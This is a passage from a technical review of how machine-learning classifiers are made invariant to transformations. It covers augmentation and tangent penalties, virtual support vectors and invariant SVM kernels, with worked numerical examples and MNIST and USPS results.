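Bishop had practical reasons for removing the second-derivative term. The term has no lower bound, so an algorithm that minimised the full formula directly could drive it down indefinitely, and calculating its effect on each weight takes a lot of computation. Without it, a designer can minimise the slope penalty without generating noise, or train normally and then apply a single computed correction to the weights. Bishop presents both methods as equivalent to training with noise when the noise is small. His argument for dropping the term is essentially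 the same as Leen's, so the same reservation about the exact position of the minimum applies.

He also derives the penalty for cross-entropy, a loss for networks whose output p represents a probability. This penalty divides the squared slope of the output by p(1 − p). If the network computes p by passing a sum through the S-shaped logistic function, the result equals p(1 − p) times the squared slope of that sum. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the penalty falls mostly on inputs about which the network is unsure.

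The hinge loss does not fit this pattern because it has a kink at a margin of 1, which is exactly where the running example's original score lies. Rotations of 15 degrees either way give an average hinge loss of 0.146, and rotations of 30 degrees give 0.317. Doubling the angle roughly doubles the hinge loss, whereas the squared error roughly quadruples. A penalty on the squared slope is therefore a poor approximation to training on transformed copies when training examples lie on the edge of an SVM's margin.

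### Large distortions and training speed

Leen warns that the equivalence holds only while the variance is small. Distorting the copies more and more cannot imitate a very strong slope penalty, because the terms of order σ⁴ then stop being negligible. The variance also has an upper limit if the distortions must stay small enough for the linear approximation to hold. This fits the plateau experiment by Simard and his colleagues, in which only tangent propagation could use a very large penalty.

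Second, the equivalence applies only to the weights at the end of training. Two objectives with nearly the same minimum can take very different amounts of time to minimise. One common measure of this difficulty is the condition number, the ratio of the error's largest curvature to its smallest with respect to the weights. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is large, because a step small enough for the steep direction makes little progress in the shallow one. Leen points out that the distribution of transformations can raise or lower this ratio.

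In the running example, the error on copies rotated by an angle θ either way has curvatures for w₁ and w₂ in the ratio cos²θ to sin²θ. The condition number is 32 at 10 degrees, 3 at 30 degrees, and 1, the best possible value, at 45 degrees. Larger rotations make training easier here even though they make the tangent approximation worse.

Another practical difference is that random sampling makes the updates vary, although they are correct on average. In the running example, a single random rotation has a squared error of either 0.134 or 0.402, while the average is 0.268. For common image transformations, *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* estimates that it takes about 10,000 transformed samples to approximate the average loss for a single image well. Training needs fewer copies of each image because images share information, but the paper still puts the requirement at 50 or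 more per training image. It also finds that the loss varies less between samples when the network's slopes along the main directions of transformation are small, so the tangent penalty also reduces sampling noise.

### Comparing copies, penalties and built-in invariance

Training on copies fixes the strength of the penalty on output change. With Abu-Mostafa's hints, as Leen notes, the designer can choose this strength, and a designer who is sure of the invariance can make it very large. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, calculate the benefit for linear regression, in which the learner fits a linear function to noisy measurements. They compare two methods that receive the same transformed inputs, and the transformations leave the correct answer exactly unchanged. One method trains on the transformed inputs as extra labeled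 examples. The other fits only the original examples and requires the outputs on each original and its copies to be equal.

Let d be the number of input coordinates, N the number of original examples and v the variance of the measurement noise. Let k be the number of independent directions in which the copies differ from their originals. The expected error beyond that of the true function is then

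with equal outputs required: (d − k)·v/N

with copies as extra examples: (d − k + d′)·v/N, where d′ is between 0 and k

Requiring strict equality removes k directions from the problem. Training on copies only discourages the learner from using those directions, so it may still fit some noise along them. With 30 coordinates, 50 examples, noise variance 1 and copies that differ in 25 directions, the error is 0.1 under strict equality and can be anything from 0.1 to 0.6 with copies. If the transformations slightly change the correct answer, strict equality becomes harmful, but Yang and colleagues show that a penalty of well-chosen finite strength can still do better than the copies. The penalty also did better when they trained a deep network on CIFAR-100 photographs.

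Training on every transformed copy of the data can give the same solution as training with an infinitely strong penalty. Duan and Montúfar (2025) prove this in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* for networks with several layers but no activation functions, trained with the squared error. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but a narrow middle layer restricts which ones, and this makes the training problem non-convex. They compare training on all transformed copies, training with a penalty, and using a network whose design guarantees the invariance.

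They also compare the critical points, where the error is flat to first order and gradient descent can slow down. Augmentation and built-in invariance have the same critical points. The penalty adds more, but the extra ones are all saddles, from which the error still falls in some direction. So none of the methods has a local minimum that isn't global in the space of functions that the network can compute. As the penalty grows, its best solution moves continuously to that of the invariant network.

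These results are for groups of transformations, such as the four quarter turns, so they do not cover rotations of up to 30 degrees, which do not form a group. Quarter turns would be useless in the running example, because the only linear score invariant to them has both weights equal to zero.

For networks with activation functions, the link between augmentation and invariance is weaker. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, study equivariance, a broader property than invariance, in which transforming the input changes the output in a known way. Under certain conditions on the architecture and the loss, if every layer starts out equivariant, training on fully augmented data keeps it so. But this state can be unstable, meaning that a small disturbance to the weights grows during training. They prove that training with augmentation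 converges to equivariant layers if the non-equivariant part of the weights is penalized strongly enough, where the strength needed depends on the starting weights.

Their experiment trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with quarter turns, 30 times for each of four penalty strengths. At strength 1, the networks trained on augmented data stayed close to equivariant weights, while those trained on the original images drifted considerably. At strength 0.0001, the networks trained on augmented data also drifted. The results support the theory about training but do not show that the resulting classifiers are better, because the experiment measured distance from equivariant weights, not test accuracy. Invariance to quarter turns would also confuse 6s with 9s. The penalty is less simple to use than augmentation alone because the designer must work out which weights are equivariant.

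### The size of the transformations

Augmentation can also make a classifier worse. Chen and colleagues first analyse the ideal case, where a transformed input is exactly as likely to occur in real data as the original. Averaging over the transformations removes variation that is irrelevant to the answer, so the learned function depends less on which examples are in the training set. Real digits don't fit the ideal case, because they are mostly upright and a strongly tilted one is less likely than its upright original. Averaging still reduces the variance in such cases, but it introduces a bias, because the learner fits a different distribution from that of the real data. Augmentation helps if the reduction in variance outweighs this bias.

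Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, relate both effects to the size of the transformations. They study the generalization gap, the difference between a classifier's error on new data and on its training data. Their starting point is an earlier bound for training without augmentation:

expected gap ≤ √(2R²·I/m)

In this formula, m is the number of examples, R describes how widely the loss can vary, and I is the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights. I measures how much can be learned about the data from the weights, so it is large when the weights record details of individual examples.

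With augmentation, the bound has three parts. The first grows with how much the transformed data differ from the original data, the second with how much information the weights retain about the original examples, and the third with how sensitive training is to which transformations are drawn. Bouyahia and colleagues control all three through the diameter, which is the greatest distance that any transformation can move an input. In the running example, the diameter is 1.04 for 30-degree rotations and 2 for 60-degree rotations. For half turns it is 4, which is the distance between the two classes.

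A small diameter keeps the copies realistic but does little to stop the weights from recording individual examples. A large one hides those details but increases the other two parts. The analysis therefore favours moderate transformations, which matches common experience. In the experiments, the bound followed the measured gap. Because the bound is only an upper limit, the diameter that minimises it may not give the most accurate classifier.

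Another problem is that standard augmentation treats copies and real examples alike. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) showed that augmentation improves on training without it, but that reaching the best possible accuracy can require the learner to distinguish original inputs from transformed ones. Bouyahia and colleagues summarise the result as showing that methods that ignore this distinction, including standard augmentation, may be suboptimal or even harmful.

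This can happen in a variation on the running example in which the designer declares rotations of exactly 100 and 110 degrees, in either direction, to be harmless. Each training point then has four copies, and no copy of one point coincides with a copy of the other. Weights (−1, 0) classify all four copies of (2, 0) correctly but get the point itself wrong. Any weights that classify (2, 0) correctly can get at most two of its copies right, one from each pair of opposite rotations. The same holds for (−2, 0). A learner that counts errors over the whole augmented set would therefore choose weights that get all eight copies right but both original points wrong.

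## Virtual support vectors transform only the examples at the boundary

Training an SVM on transformed copies of every example wastes much of the work. The solution depends only on the support vectors, so a copy that lands well clear of the boundary on the correct side does not change the result, although the program still has to process it. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, therefore proposed transforming only the support vectors. They presented this as the first way to give an SVM knowledge about invariances. The method has three steps:

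1. Train an SVM on the original examples and keep its support vectors.
2. Transform each support vector in every chosen way, keeping its label. The copies are the virtual support vectors.
3. Train a new SVM on the copies, with or without the original support vectors.

With ten digits, each digit's SVM goes through these steps with its own support vectors. The method needs only a program that makes the transformed copies, so it also works for transformations that have no tangent vector, such as mirroring.

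In the running example, both training points are support vectors, and the first SVM has weights (0.5, 0). The copies of (2, 0) rotated by ±30 degrees score 0.866, which is correct but inside the margin. Training on the copies raises the first weight to 0.577, the same value as with the squared error, and the copies then score 1. The original point scores 1.155, and the margin narrows from 4 to 3.46. Two copies are enough for all rotations between them, because the score after a rotation by α is 1.155 cos α, which is lowest at ±30 degrees.

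Retraining lowers the worst-case hinge loss from 0.134 to zero, but the boundary remains the vertical line through the origin, so no decisions change. The boundary stays there because the example is symmetric. With less regular data, retraining usually moves the boundary too.

### Why support vectors, and where the reasoning fails

Burges and Schölkopf (1996), in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, explain that transforming only the support vectors should be enough, because these examples alone determine the solution and those that the SVM classifies correctly are close to the boundary. SVMs with different kernels also tend to have the same support vectors, which suggests that these examples are informative about the task itself, not just one classifier.

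The theorem that only the support vectors determine the solution applies to the original training set, not to the transformed copies, which the first SVM was not trained on. An example can be far enough from the boundary to have no influence on that SVM and still have a transformed copy that crosses the boundary.

This happens if we add the point (3, 6) with label +1 to the running example, along with its mirror image (−3, −6) with label −1. With weights (0.5, 0), the new point has a score of 1.5, so it is not a support vector and the first SVM does not change. But rotating the point by +30 degrees, which the designer has declared harmless, moves it to (−0.402, 6.696), on the wrong side of the boundary.

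| Second SVM trained on | Weights | Score of (3, 6) after +30° |
|---|---|---|
| no copies (first SVM only) | (0.5, 0) | −0.201 |
| copies of the support vectors | (0.577, 0) | −0.232 |
| copies of all four points | (0.687, 0.191) | 1.000 |

There is a linear classifier that classifies every permitted rotation correctly, but the three steps do not find it, because they never rotate the point (3, 6). The copies of the support vectors make the error slightly worse.

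The size of the movement explains the failure. The point (3, 6) lies 1 unit beyond the edge of the first SVM's margin, and the rotation moves it by 3.47 units. If no transformation could move a non-support example further than its distance from the margin, its copies would stay outside the first SVM's margin. The shortcut is therefore safest for small transformations, such as shifting a digit by one pixel. (A separate objection, that the method does nothing to keep the score steady far from the boundary, led to penalties that act on all the training data.)

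In *Homogenised Virtual Support Vector Machines*, Walder and Lovell object that the second training run treats the copies as unrelated examples, although the designer knows which ones came from the same original and should have similar scores. Their version penalises the squared differences between scores within each such group. If two support vectors have the same label, their scores differ by the same amount, apart from sign, as their shortfalls from the required margin. Standard SVM software already handles these shortfalls, so it needs only a small modification and takes about as long to run.

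They tested the idea on 15 random points in a square, where the correct boundary was a circle around the centre. Each point had one copy, rotated by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). Averaged over 100 repetitions, the error fell as the penalty grew stronger, whatever the setting for margin violations. This test favours a strong penalty because rotating a point by any angle about the centre of the circle leaves its class unchanged. With digits, where only small rotations are harmless, too strong a penalty could increase the error.

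### One-pixel shifts on MNIST

Burges and Schölkopf tested the three steps on MNIST with the kernel (x·z)⁵. They shifted every support vector by one pixel up, down, left and right, then trained the second set of SVMs with the same kernel and settings as the first. The test error fell from 1.4 to 1.0 percent, or about 40 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. Only the training images changed between the two runs, so the improvement comes from the shifts.

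The gain differed between digits. The SVM that separates 6s from the rest made 30 mistakes before and 18 after, while the one for 4s made 30 both times. None of the ten SVMs became worse.

The first ten SVMs had about 1,950 support vectors each, out of 60,000 images, so each second SVM trained on about 7,800 shifted copies. Shifting the whole training set in four directions would have produced 240,000. Even so, Burges and Schölkopf report that the procedure doubled the total training time, so training on the copies took about as long as training on all the original images. More than half of the copies became support vectors of the new machine. Because the copies were made from support vectors, they are hard examples, and an SVM takes longer to process them than clearly written digits.

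The additional support vectors also slow the finished classifier. An SVM scores a new image by computing the kernel between that image and every support vector, multiplying each value by a learned weight, and adding the results. The ten original machines had 19,523 support vectors in total, and the retrained machines had 44,444.

### Replacing the support vectors with a smaller set

Burges and Schölkopf recovered the speed with a second technique, the reduced set. It replaces the support vectors with far fewer artificial vectors whose weighted sum in the kernel's feature space is close to the original sum.

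In the running example, the retrained SVM has four support vectors, the two rotated copies of each training point, each with weight 1/12. Multiplying each vector by its weight and label and adding the results gives (0.577, 0). A single dot product with this vector produces the same score as using all four support vectors.

With a curved boundary, an exact replacement is usually impossible, so the program has to search for good artificial vectors. The search is very slow because it adjusts about 50,000 numbers at once, but it runs only once, before the classifier is used. Burges and Schölkopf asked for a set with one fiftieth as many vectors as the retrained machines.

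| | Plain SVM | Virtual support vectors | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors in the ten machines | 19,523 | 44,444 | 890 |
| Test error | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Mistakes by the SVM for 6s | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Mistakes by the SVM for 7s | 43 | 39 | 57 |

The reduced machine needs 22 times fewer multiplications and additions than the plain SVM and is more accurate overall, but the approximation is rough. For the first five digits, the search reduced the squared distance to the original solution by a factor of only 2.4 on average before progress became too slow, and the SVM for 7s was worse than before any shifts. Burges and Schölkopf found it striking that such a rough approximation still gave good results.

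The reduced set needs its own threshold, which a designer should not choose using the images that trained the classifier. Leaving the 60,000 unshifted images out of the second training run had the unexpected benefit of making them available for this choice.

Convolutional networks still did better than the reduced set, which took about 650,000 operations per digit. LeNet5 had an error of 0.9 percent with about 350,000 operations, and a combination of several networks had an error of 0.7 percent with about 450,000. Burges and Schölkopf had by then trained another virtual support vector machine, with a different kernel, that had an error of 0.8 percent. They also suggested adding copies with small rotations and changes in line thickness, and keeping only the copies that provide new information about the boundary.

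### The 2002 result on MNIST

DeCoste and Schölkopf used the same method with a wider range of shifts to achieve the record they reported in 2002. LeCun and Cortes, in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, list its error as 0.56 percent, with a degree-9 polynomial kernel. DeCoste and Schölkopf also report considerably shorter training times than earlier SVM methods had.

Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, reports that each support vector appeared in 13 positions: its original place, the eight neighbouring positions one pixel away, and four more two pixels up, down, left and right. The images had also been deslanted by a program that finds the axis of a digit closest to vertical and slides the rows of pixels sideways until that axis is upright.

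Deslanting uses a known invariance differently, by removing the variation from every image before training and classification. It seems to have contributed little here, since LeCun and Cortes list the same error of 0.68 percent for one-pixel shifts alone, with and without deslanting. The drop to 0.56 percent probably comes from the two-pixel shifts, although they list no result for those shifts without deslanting.

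The difference between 0.68 and 0.56 percent is 12 test digits, so such a ranking may partly reflect chance. Keysers compared four leading systems by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test set and counting how often one system beat another. The probability was only 0.60 that the virtual support vector machine was really better than a system that matched the outlines of digits and had an error of 0.63 percent. The probability was 0.96 that a convolutional network with an error of 0.42 percent was better than the virtual support vector machine.

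Keysers also warns that MNIST has no separate set of images for tuning a method. Some groups may have tried several settings on the test digits and published the best result, which would make the reported error too low. He exempts the convolutional network, whose designers chose its settings on part of the training images, and an image-matching system tuned entirely on the USPS digits. In 1996, Burges and Schölkopf reduced the error from 1.4 to 1.0 percent by changing only the training images, which is better evidence for virtual support vectors than the record.

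All four systems that Keysers compared accounted for variation in the images, either by using virtual examples or by deforming one image to match another. The type of classifier mattered less, since nearest neighbours, SVMs and neural networks all did well. Only eight test digits were misclassified by all four systems.

### Eight million transformed digits on one processor

The convolutional network in that comparison trained on a richer set of transformations. For each image, a program drew a random displacement for every pixel and smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together. These elastic distortions bend a stroke in one place and stretch it in another, somewhat as handwriting does. For a network with 800 hidden units and no built-in tolerance to shifts, LeCun and Cortes list error rates of 1.6 percent without distorted copies, 1.1 percent with simple distortions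 such as shifts and slants, and 0.7 percent with elastic ones.

A neural network can train on very many such copies because it processes them one after another and can then discard them. Keysers puts the total at about 1,000 versions of each original and sees this as a slight advantage over the other classifiers. A standard SVM solver works on the whole training set at once, and the number of possible kernel values grows with the square of the set's size, reaching about 66 trillion for 8.1 million examples.

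In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007) trained an SVM on that many digits with a single processor and described the results as state of the art. They combined their earlier strategy for selecting transformed examples with LASVM, an algorithm by Bordes and colleagues that trains an SVM one example at a time.

LASVM keeps only the current support vectors as a summary of the examples it has seen. When a new example arrives, it adjusts the solution, then corrects the weights of a couple of stored examples. According to *Fast Kernel Learning Algorithms* (2007), a page on Bottou's research site, one pass over the data is enough to match the accuracy of an ordinary SVM. LASVM processes most examples only once and does not keep them in memory.

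The algorithm can also choose which example to process next, picking those close to the current decision boundary instead of taking them in order. Burges and Schölkopf had suggested in 1996 keeping only the informative copies. The algorithm does this during training, while the boundary is still moving.

The program generated each transformed digit when the algorithm needed it, so the digits did not have to be stored as files. Loosli and colleagues report that one experiment used about 700 megabytes of memory for the data needed to generate digits, 500 megabytes for recently transformed digits and 6.5 gigabytes for kernel values. Storing all the training images at one byte per pixel would have taken about 6.4 gigabytes.

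Loosli and Bottou's code for generating the digits is available as *The infinite MNIST dataset*, and it gives every image a number. Images 0 to 9,999 are the MNIST test images, the next 60,000 are the training images, and all images from 70,000 upwards are transformed training images. Images 70,000 and 130,000, for example, are different deformations of the first training image. The number fully determines the image, so two researchers who generate image 5,000,000 get the same picture. The numbering provides about a trillion different images.

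The code generates copies quickly by combining stored tangent vectors for the training images with pseudo-random displacement fields. Simard and his colleagues had introduced the tangent vectors to avoid generating copies.

The first 8.1 million of these images form a collection called MNIST8M, which starts with the training set and holds 135 versions of each training image, including the original. Other researchers used it to test kernel methods on large datasets. *Generic Inference in Latent Gaussian Process Models* (2016) reports an error of 1.54 percent after 19 hours of training on it, compared with 2.77 percent in an earlier experiment on the ordinary MNIST images. The extra images helped considerably, but the error was still slightly higher than that of the plain SVM from 1996.

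Some uses of the collection are poor tests of accuracy on new handwriting. *A Divide-and-Conquer Solver for Kernel Support Vector Machines* (2013) divides MNIST8M at random into 8 million training and 100,000 test images to compare methods of training SVMs. For each test image, the training set then contains on average more than 130 other versions of the same original. The split still allows a fair comparison of how quickly different programs solve the same problem, but a low test error mainly shows that a classifier can recognise another deformation of a digit it has already seen. The untouched MNIST test images are a better measure of how it would handle a new writer.

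### From random copies to hard ones

Training on the transformed copies with the highest loss brings training closer to the worst-case objective. If a program draws one random transformation of each example at each step, it minimises the average-case objective. If it draws several and trains only on the one with the highest loss, the result depends more on the most harmful transformations as the number drawn increases.

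The effect is easy to calculate for the running example if we use the plain SVM's weights, (0.5, 0), and assume that every angle from -30 to 30 degrees is equally likely.

| Random rotations drawn | Average hinge loss of the hardest one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.112 |
| 50 | 0.129 |
| every permitted rotation | 0.134 |

The first row is the average-case loss and the last is the worst-case loss. Ten candidates close about three quarters of the gap between them. When images can be deformed in many ways, the most harmful combination of deformations may be rare, and random sampling could need far more candidates to get close to the worst-case loss.

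LASVM selects from the whole training set, so it does not search for the hardest version of each example separately. With the hinge loss, this makes little difference for an example whose versions are all correct by a margin of at least 1, since such an example adds nothing to the worst-case objective either. LASVM's selection can also repair the failure involving (3, 6). The rotated copy of that point scores −0.232, closer to the boundary than any copy of (2, 0), so a program that includes it among the candidates will select it. Training on it then gives the weights (0.687, 0.191), which correctly classify every permitted rotation of all four points.

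Selecting copies close to the boundary is still different from selecting those with a high loss. A copy with label +1 and a score of −3 has a hinge loss of 4 and would contribute heavily to the worst-case objective, but it is far from the boundary, so the selection tends to skip it. This can help if the transformation has gone too far and turned a 4 into something that readers would call a 9. *Fast Kernel Learning Algorithms* reports that on noisy data, SVMs trained with this selection keep fewer support vectors and are slightly more accurate. However, the procedure does not minimise any stated worst-case objective, and a copy that the classifier gets badly wrong may never enter training.

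## Invariance built into the support vector objective and the kernel

Virtual examples give an SVM more data and leave its objective alone. In 1997, Schölkopf and colleagues did the reverse, adding the squared slope from tangent propagation to the objective and calling the result an invariant hyperplane. Training minimises

(1 − γ)·‖w‖² + γ · mean of (w·t)²

and still requires label times score to be at least 1 on every example. The mean runs over the tangent vectors t of the training examples, and w·t is the slope of the score along the transformation. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary SVM, and as γ approaches 1 the slopes count for more and more. Both terms are convex, so the training problem remains convex.

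### Rescaling the inputs

The new objective doesn't need a new training program. It equals wᵀCw, where

C = (1 − γ)·I + γ · mean of t tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and t tᵀ is the matrix with entries tᵢtⱼ. If v = C^½ w, then ‖v‖² equals wᵀCw and the score w·x equals v·(C^−½ x). Minimising the new objective is therefore the same as training an ordinary SVM on the rescaled inputs C^−½ x.

In the running example, the tangent vectors are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the only non-zero entry of t tᵀ is a 4 for the second coordinate. With γ = 0.5, C has 0.5 and 2.5 on its diagonal. The program multiplies the first coordinate by 1/√0.5 = 1.414 and the second by 1/√2.5 = 0.632, which shrinks the second by a factor of 2.24 relative to the first. Small rotations of the two training points mainly change the second coordinate, so the rescaling reduces their effect. The distance from (2, 0) to its copy rotated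 by 30 degrees falls from 26 percent of the distance between the classes to 13 percent.

With images, the rescaling shrinks the combinations of pixels that change most when the digit moves. Schölkopf and his colleagues say that, for shifts, this puts more emphasis on the relative proportions of ink in the image and less on the positions of lines. The finished classifier is as fast as before because the program can rescale the support vectors in advance. Further transformations only add terms to C, so training time hardly changes. The penalty doesn't depend on labels, so the mean can also include unlabeled images.

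The rescaling was tested on 5,000 MNIST training digits and all 10,000 test digits, with horizontal and vertical shifts. The derivation assumes a linear classifier, but in the tests the rescaling was followed by a degree-4 polynomial kernel, which is far more accurate on digits.

| Degree-4 kernel on 5,000 training digits | Test error |
|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 4.0% |
| Rescaled inputs, γ = 0.6 | 3.6% |
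| Rescaled inputs, γ = 0.9 | 4.2% |
| Virtual support vectors | 2.8% |
| Local kernel | 3.1% |
| Local kernel with virtual support vectors | 2.0% |

The 3.6 percent is slightly optimistic because it is the best result from four values of γ compared on the test digits themselves. Virtual support vectors still did much better. The local kernel uses a different kind of knowledge, which pixels are neighbours. It multiplies two images pixel by pixel, adds up the products within small overlapping patches, squares each patch's total, then adds up these squares and squares their sum. This emphasises combinations of nearby pixels, which vary less than combinations of distant ones when a digit bends or moves. Combining the two kinds of knowledge gave the lowest error, so they complement each other.

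### Tangent vectors in the feature space

Rescaling the pixels before applying a nonlinear kernel is inconsistent, because the SVM's weights are in the kernel's feature space and the penalty should use slopes in that space. Chapelle and Schölkopf call this combination a hybrid with unclear theoretical foundations. Their 2001 method moves the construction into the feature space, where each example x has a mapped version Φ(x) and a tangent vector dΦ(x), the direction in which Φ(x) starts to move when x is transformed.

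The difficulty is that C would have a row for every feature-space coordinate, and there may be infinitely many. Chapelle and Schölkopf avoid constructing it by using only inner products between tangent vectors, which the kernel supplies:

dΦ(x)·dΦ(z) ≈ K(x+dx, z+dz) − K(x+dx, z) − K(x, z+dz) + K(x, z)

Here dx and dz are the small changes that the transformation makes to x and z. For example, the kernel (x·z)² has a feature space with three coordinates. In that space, the tangent vector of (2, 0) under rotation is (0, 5.66, 0), and its squared length is 32. The formula uses only kernel values and gives the same 32 after division by the squared angle.

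These inner products form a matrix with one row and one column per tangent vector. The program has to find all the matrix's eigenvectors, which takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of rows. This is easy for 317 images and one shift, but the full MNIST training set with six transformations would produce a matrix with 360,000 rows and about 130 billion entries.

A second version avoids this growth with the number of transformations. In the feature space, n training examples span at most n dimensions, so each example can be described by n coordinates that preserve every inner product between examples. The method then trains a linear invariant hyperplane on those coordinates. It loses any part of a tangent vector that lies outside this span. It also still needs an n-by-n matrix, and Chapelle and Schölkopf acknowledged that MNIST would require a large-scale version.

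### The circle and the USPS digits

The first test used 30 random points in a square. The correct boundary was a circle around the centre, and the known transformation was rotation. The kernel was Gaussian, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width σ. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the error was 6.25 percent for the plain SVM, 3.87 percent with virtual examples and 1.11 percent with the invariant method.

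The error kept falling as γ approached 1, but this result, like Walder and Lovell's circle test, provides little evidence about digits. The best γ also depended on the kernel width.

For the second test, they divided the USPS training set into 23 subsets of 317 images and trained classifiers to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using a degree-3 polynomial kernel. The transformation was a one-pixel shift, upward or to the right. The invariant method again had lower errors than virtual examples, although all the average errors were between about 5.4 and 6.8 percent. Horizontal shifts helped more, perhaps because the USPS digits are already centred vertically. The circle problem's thirty points in the plane nearly span the relevant part of the feature space, but 317 images of 256 pixels do not, so the two versions of the method differed much more here than on the circle.

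The baseline was an SVM trained on every original image and a shifted copy of each, not the three-step virtual support vector procedure, so its higher error can't be due to leaving out examples far from the boundary. But the copies were shifted in only one direction, while the penalty squares the slope and so discourages changes in both directions. Copies shifted both ways would have made a fairer comparison.

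### Invariant scores and invariant labels

Chapelle and Schölkopf attribute the gap to the fact that virtual examples enforce invariance only near the boundary. If an example and its copy both lie well outside the margin, neither becomes a support vector, and their scores can differ by any amount. The slope penalty, however, applies at every training point.

Whether this matters depends on what should stay constant. Classification requires the label to stay the same under the transformation, and far from the boundary it does so even if the score changes. Schölkopf and colleagues had already observed that an invariant score is sufficient for an invariant label but necessary only at the support vectors. They wanted the score to be invariant everywhere because the support vectors are not known before training. Chapelle and Schölkopf add that the distance from the boundary indicates how probable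 the class is, and a small shift of a digit should not change that probability much.

Two variations on the running example show how the penalty can help or harm. Each adds one point with label +1 and its mirror image with label −1, and uses γ = 0.5 for training.

| Added point | Weights, plain SVM | Weights, invariant hyperplane | Lowest score over permitted rotations, plain | Same, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
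| (3, 6) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.6) | −0.201 | 0.266 |
| (10, 10) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.472) | 0.866 | 0.394 |

The lowest score is taken over the points with label +1, and the points with label −1 mirror them. The point (3, 6) is the one that virtual support vectors missed. Its steep slope increases the penalty, which tilts the boundary, and every permitted rotation is then classified correctly.

Under the plain SVM, the score of (10, 10) stays above 1.8 for all permitted rotations, so the point is never misclassified. But its tangent vector is long, so it dominates the penalty, and the weights shift to reduce the variation in its score. This shift lowers the minimum score of (2, 0) from 0.866 to 0.394. A linear classifier has few weights to adjust, so steadying the score at one point can lower it at another. A flexible kernel would reduce this conflict.

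The USPS result is compatible with Chapelle and Schölkopf's explanation but does not test it. Schölkopf and his colleagues had suggested a version that could test it, in which a first training run finds the support vectors and the penalty then applies only to them. If the benefit comes from steady scores far from the boundary, this version should do worse than the full penalty. Chapelle and Schölkopf did not include it in their comparison.

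### Kernels that compare sets of transformed inputs

A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, so another option is to make the kernel itself ignore harmless differences. Kernel jittering, which DeCoste and Burl introduced in 2000, replaces K(x, z) with K(x, z′), where z′ is the transformed copy of z that lies closest to x in the feature space. The training set stays the same size, but each kernel value requires a search. Pozdnoukhov and Bengio (2003), in *From Samples to Objects in Kernel Methods*, object that classifying a new image also requires a search for every support vector. The jittered kernel may also depend on which input is transformed, and it may not be positive definite. If it isn't, it doesn't equal an inner product in any space, and the SVM's training problem can lose its convexity.

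For some transformations, a formula can replace the search. If a signal's strength may vary from 0.5 to 1.5 times its recorded value, the permitted versions form a line segment, and the distance to the nearest point on it is easy to calculate. Pozdnoukhov and Bengio used this distance in a Gaussian kernel to classify recordings of brain activity from people imagining a movement of the left or right hand. With 413 training recordings, errors on the 100 test recordings fell from 9 to 6. They reported only 79 percent confidence that the improvement was real. Unlike the slope penalty, this kernel includes the limit on the transformation.

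Tangent vectors can also enter the kernel. In *Invariances in Kernel Methods* (2004), Pozdnoukhov and Bengio compare two inputs x and z by multiplying a Gaussian kernel by a factor for each transformation. The factor is larger when x lies near the line through z along z's tangent vector. If all the widths are 1 and the factor is 1 plus a Gaussian of the distance to that line, the point (2, 0) has similarity 1.15 to its copy rotated by 30 degrees, but only 0.93 to a point equally far away along the horizontal axis. An ordinary Gaussian kernel gives 0.59 for both. A more elaborate version represents each input as a spread-out distribution and measures how much two of them overlap. Its tangent terms carry a factor that shrinks with the number of input coordinates. With equal widths, this factor is 0.82 for two coordinates and less than 10⁻²² for 256 pixels, so for images the kernel is effectively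 an ordinary Gaussian.

Haasdonk and Burkhardt offer two general constructions, both of which accept limited rotations and discrete changes. One averages an existing kernel over all pairs of transformed versions of x and z. This always gives a valid kernel, but the averaging can remove the invariance information it is meant to add. In the running example with a linear kernel, the average of a point's rotations up to 30 degrees is the point itself multiplied by 0.955, so the new kernel is just 0.912 times the old one. The other replaces the distance in a kernel such as the Gaussian with the smallest distance between a transformed version of x and one of z. It captures the transformation set more accurately but may not be positive definite. On the USPS digits, they report an error of 3.2 percent for a Gaussian kernel averaged over shifts, the same as for virtual support vectors, compared with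 4.5 percent without invariance.

### Burges's theorem on shifted images

Chapelle and Schölkopf justify working with local invariance by citing a result of Burges, which they summarise as ruling out any non-trivial kernel that is globally invariant. The theorem is narrower than this. Burges, in *Eliminating invariances by preprocessing for kernel-based methods*, a patent that dates from 1997, considers a column of N pixels that wraps around, so that ink leaving at the top comes back at the bottom. A shift by a fraction α of a pixel blends each pixel with its neighbour:

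x′ᵢ = (1 − α)·xᵢ + α·xᵢ₊₁, with α between 0 and 1

By the theorem, a differentiable function of the pixels that keeps its value under all these shifts, for every possible column, can depend only on the sum of the pixels. Joining an image's columns end to end extends the result to whole images. A classifier built on such a kernel could therefore use only the total amount of ink in a digit.

Burges proves this with differential equations, but the blending explains it. A half-pixel shift turns the striped column (1, 0, 1, 0) into uniform grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so an invariant function must give both the same value. The column (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) after one half-pixel shift and (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5) after two, and it approaches (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) as the shifts continue. All columns with the same total converge to the same grey, so a continuous function that is unchanged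 by each shift must give them all the same value.

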